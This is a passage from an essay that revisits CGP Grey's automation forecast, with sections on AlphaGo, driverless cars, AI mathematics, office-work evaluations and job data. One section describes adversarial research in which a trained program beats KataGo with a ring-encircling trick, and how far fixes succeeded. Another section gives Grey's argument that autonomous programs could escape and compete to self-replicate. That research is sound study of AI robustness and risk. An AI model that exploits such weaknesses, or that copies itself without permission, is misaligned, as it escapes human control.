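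Grey admired that the plot doesn't need a superintelligence. Ava reads faces extremely well, and he thought the story would work even if she were otherwise no cleverer than a person. This is a more modest worry than the "near God" of 2015, and AlphaGo is better evidence for it, since AlphaGo also had a single skill that people exercise by feel. But Caleb is a fictional character, so his giving in can't settle whether Haran would have held out.

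Grey had also become less troubled about keeping such a machine. He imagined conscious toasters that love toasting bread and never suffer, and concluded that a world with them would be better than one without. A more complicated machine that enjoyed its captivity still made him uneasy, though. Haran said a toaster aware of other options would seem enslaved to him.

The hosts treated their own jobs more lightly, joking at the start of Hello Internet's *Podcast of the Century* (August 2017) that machines would replace them both within two or three hundred episodes and that it would be very nice to collect the revenues from an automated show. They could joke about this because they would own the machine, which was Gans's point about who gains from automation.

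### Grey's review of the video

Grey's later statements about AI come mostly from Cortex, a podcast about working life that he makes with Myke Hurley. They recorded two episodes on AI in September and October 2022 because programs had begun to produce pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterwards. In the second episode, *AI Art Will Make Marionettes Of Us All*, one of them remarks that the subject seems to have taken over the world since the previous episode.

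In August 2024, Grey and Hurley marked the tenth anniversary of "Humans Need Not Apply" with the Cortex episode *Is AI Still Doom?*. People mostly remember the video for its self-driving cars. Grey, who had rewatched it that morning, said he had put the physical machines first because viewers could look at them. The second half mattered most to him, and he had addressed it to people who worked at computers and thought automation would affect only other people. Hurley remembered being one of them. He had admired the video in 2014 and told a friend that machines would never take his job, which he now called denial.

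Grey said his timetable for cars had been "totally wrong". He had expected that within ten years he would be able to order a driverless car as easily as a taxi, almost anywhere. In 2024 he could have done so in Phoenix, where he had spent much of the year and where Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, ran driverless cars. Most of the passengers he saw looked like tourists filming the empty driver's seat. He thought the most mistaken line in the video was that the cars don't need to be perfect, only better than people. He hadn't appreciated how much people would demand perfection from a machine, and he thought many would accept a greater risk if they were in control. Hurley thought people want to blame a person, rather than an algorithm, after a crash.

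Self-driving cars had also changed. Grey had been using his parents' car, which drives itself under supervision, and said the manufacturer had replaced all the human-written code with a neural network trained on video of human drivers. The old system obeyed its rules but didn't drive like a person, whereas the new one merged and handled stop signs so much like a person that he found it "spooky". Drivers' knowledge is partly tacit, in that they can't write down everything they do at a junction. The engineers got around this by training the network on what people had done, as DeepMind had with its policy network.

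Grey concluded that physical automation had gone more slowly than he expected, while software had been slow for years and then "terrifyingly fast" for the last two. He had started to ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for second opinions, including on medical matters. He was also pretty sure that Claude could already do the jobs of several people he knew. They still had those jobs, which he attributed to a kind of inertia. Employers only begin to adopt a machine when it becomes cheaper and faster than a person. Organisations seldom rebuild something that works, so the change often has to wait for new organisations to replace them.

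This is a sensible amendment, but it makes the forecast even harder to test. If people keep their jobs, either the machines can't do them or employers haven't got round to using the machines, and Grey offered only his impression that employers were being slow. Hurley, by contrast, expected fewer job losses than he had in 2022, because the models made things up and businesses would hesitate to depend on them. Grey agreed that nobody could be certain such a system was not making a mistake, but he cared more about how fast the models were improving.

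His fear of disaster had grown too. He thought most outcomes beyond a certain point would be extremely bad for humanity, and he compared AI to a biological weapon, which can escape and then change in ways its makers never planned. As in 2015, he used germs to argue that it doesn't matter whether AI is conscious. His new argument was that programs that can act on their own will compete to spread and survive, so evolution will shape them whatever their makers intend. But as long as people decide which programs to copy, the ones that spread will be those people find useful, and the result may be closer to dog breeding than to smallpox. The comparison with germs holds only if programs can copy themselves without permission.

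The video has since been retitled several times. It was called "Automation: How Humans Became Horses" in October 2025 and "Humans Are Becoming Horses" in January 2026, and has also appeared as "What Happened to Horses Is Happening to Us". The new titles describe something already under way, whereas the original sounds like a notice about the future. YouTubers often change titles to attract viewers, so this is weak evidence that Grey thinks the forecast has come true. By June 2026 the video had more than 18 million views.

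### Go without human teachers

DeepMind soon removed the part of AlphaGo that had depended on human games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which began by playing at random and learned only from games against itself. One network both suggested moves and judged positions. Training adjusted it to predict who had won each game and to favour the moves that the tree search had preferred, which were usually better than its own first choices. As the network improved, so did the searches, which gave it better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games it played against the version that had defeated Lee.

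McAfee and Brynjolfsson's remark about doing without human knowledge is nearly right for AlphaGo Zero, which started with little more than the rules. So a machine can acquire what people call intuition without people to imitate. It needs a great deal of practice, though, which AlphaGo Zero could get because a computer can simulate a game of Go exactly and determine who won.

Lee retired in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In The New York Times' *Defeated by A.I., a Legend in the Board Game Go Warns* (2024), he said that losing had felt like the collapse of his world and that he could no longer enjoy the game. Fan Hui was the first professional AlphaGo beat, and his friends joke that he is the first professional to become famous for losing. He told Radiolab's *The Alien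 in the Room* (2025) that Go had always been like a mirror to him, because players can see their own minds on the board.

AlphaGo had not taken Lee's job in the sense that Grey's video meant, because tournaments still invited people and audiences still watched them. The same was true of chess after Deep Blue, and people were still contesting the world championship when Grey and Haran discussed it in Hello Internet's *World's Most Interesting Podcast* (2016). But games are a poor guide to what happens to other work after machines get better at it, because spectators care who is playing, whereas few customers care who checked their insurance claim.

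The professionals who stayed got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves rose markedly after programs overtook people. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good. Some of the improvement may be memorisation, since players now study with the programs, but the increase in new moves suggests it isn't all copying.

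### How an amateur can beat a superhuman program

Researchers later found a serious weakness in programs of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's and plays better than any person. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it easily. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacking program's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, whereas a competent human player would see the danger many moves earlier.

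People can also use the trick. The Financial Times reported in *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023) that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

Repairs have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues tested three, training a new attacker against each repaired program. KataGo's developers had added examples of the trick to its training, but the new attacker still won 91 per cent of its games. When the researchers alternated between training the attacker and the defender over several rounds, the final attacker won 81 per cent. They also built a program with a different kind of neural network, which lost 78 per cent of its games to the attacker. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

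This weakens the inference that a program that beats an expert has the expert's understanding, though AlphaGo's victory was still real, since Lee was also trying to win and took only one of the five games. A program can judge ordinary positions better than any professional and still misjudge a position that no sensible opponent would create. In a tournament such a mistake loses a point, but in a car or a hospital the rare case may matter most, as Autor suspected about learning programs in 2014.

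### What machines could do by late 2026

Driving is the clearest test of Grey's forecast. Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Yet California barred the cars from freeways that month, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. The cars already met Grey's 2014 standard, but regulators were applying the stricter one he had come to expect by 2024.

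The effect on drivers was still small. If a full-time taxi driver gives a hundred rides a week, half a million rides is the work of about 5,000 drivers, or less than 0.2 per cent of the 3 million American driving jobs in the video.

Mathematics went much faster, although it seems far harder to most people. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 open problems most discussed in papers that mathematicians and AI had resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Mathematicians often say they rely on intuition to choose which approach to a proof is worth trying, so the inference from AlphaGo has held up very well in their field.

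Stephen Cave, who directs a centre for the study of intelligence at Cambridge, described the same contrast to Radiolab in December 2025. His colleagues put AI programs into a simple three-dimensional world and have them look for food, using tests that psychologists designed for animals. The programs struggled to press a lever or recognise an edge. Cave said they lacked the common sense of a mouse, though they could do mathematics far better than people. How hard a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Clearing a table may be harder to automate than Go, which seemed like the hard case in 2016 because only a few people can play it brilliantly.

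Office work falls in between. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two were about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

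These failures of judgement are evidence against Grey's impression in 2024 that Claude could already do his acquaintances' jobs. But research is more demanding than much office work, and two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. A score of 82 per cent on work with no fixed right answer would also have surprised most people in 2016.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof line by line and score a game of Go, so a program can practise both with reliable feedback. Nobody has a comparable check on whether a report picked out the right findings. This difference explains the chasm better than a division between calculation and intuition does, since people need intuition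 both to find a proof and to choose a Go move.

### What had happened to jobs

American unemployment was about 6 per cent when Grey released the video. It was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). In the twelve years between, nothing happened on the scale of the Great Depression, to which Grey had compared what was coming.

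Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman saw the effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, which fits Grey's warning to people who work at computers better than his forecast for drivers. It also estimated that construction connected with data centres employed 319,000 more people than expected from the earlier trend, though those jobs may end when the construction is finished.

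The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than falling sales, or it may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out people companies never hired. If Grey is right that organisations are slow to replace what works, vacancies should fall before mass layoffs begin. Hiring had stalled by November 2026, but it also stalls when employers are nervous about the economy, and the national figures can't separate that from the effect of AI.
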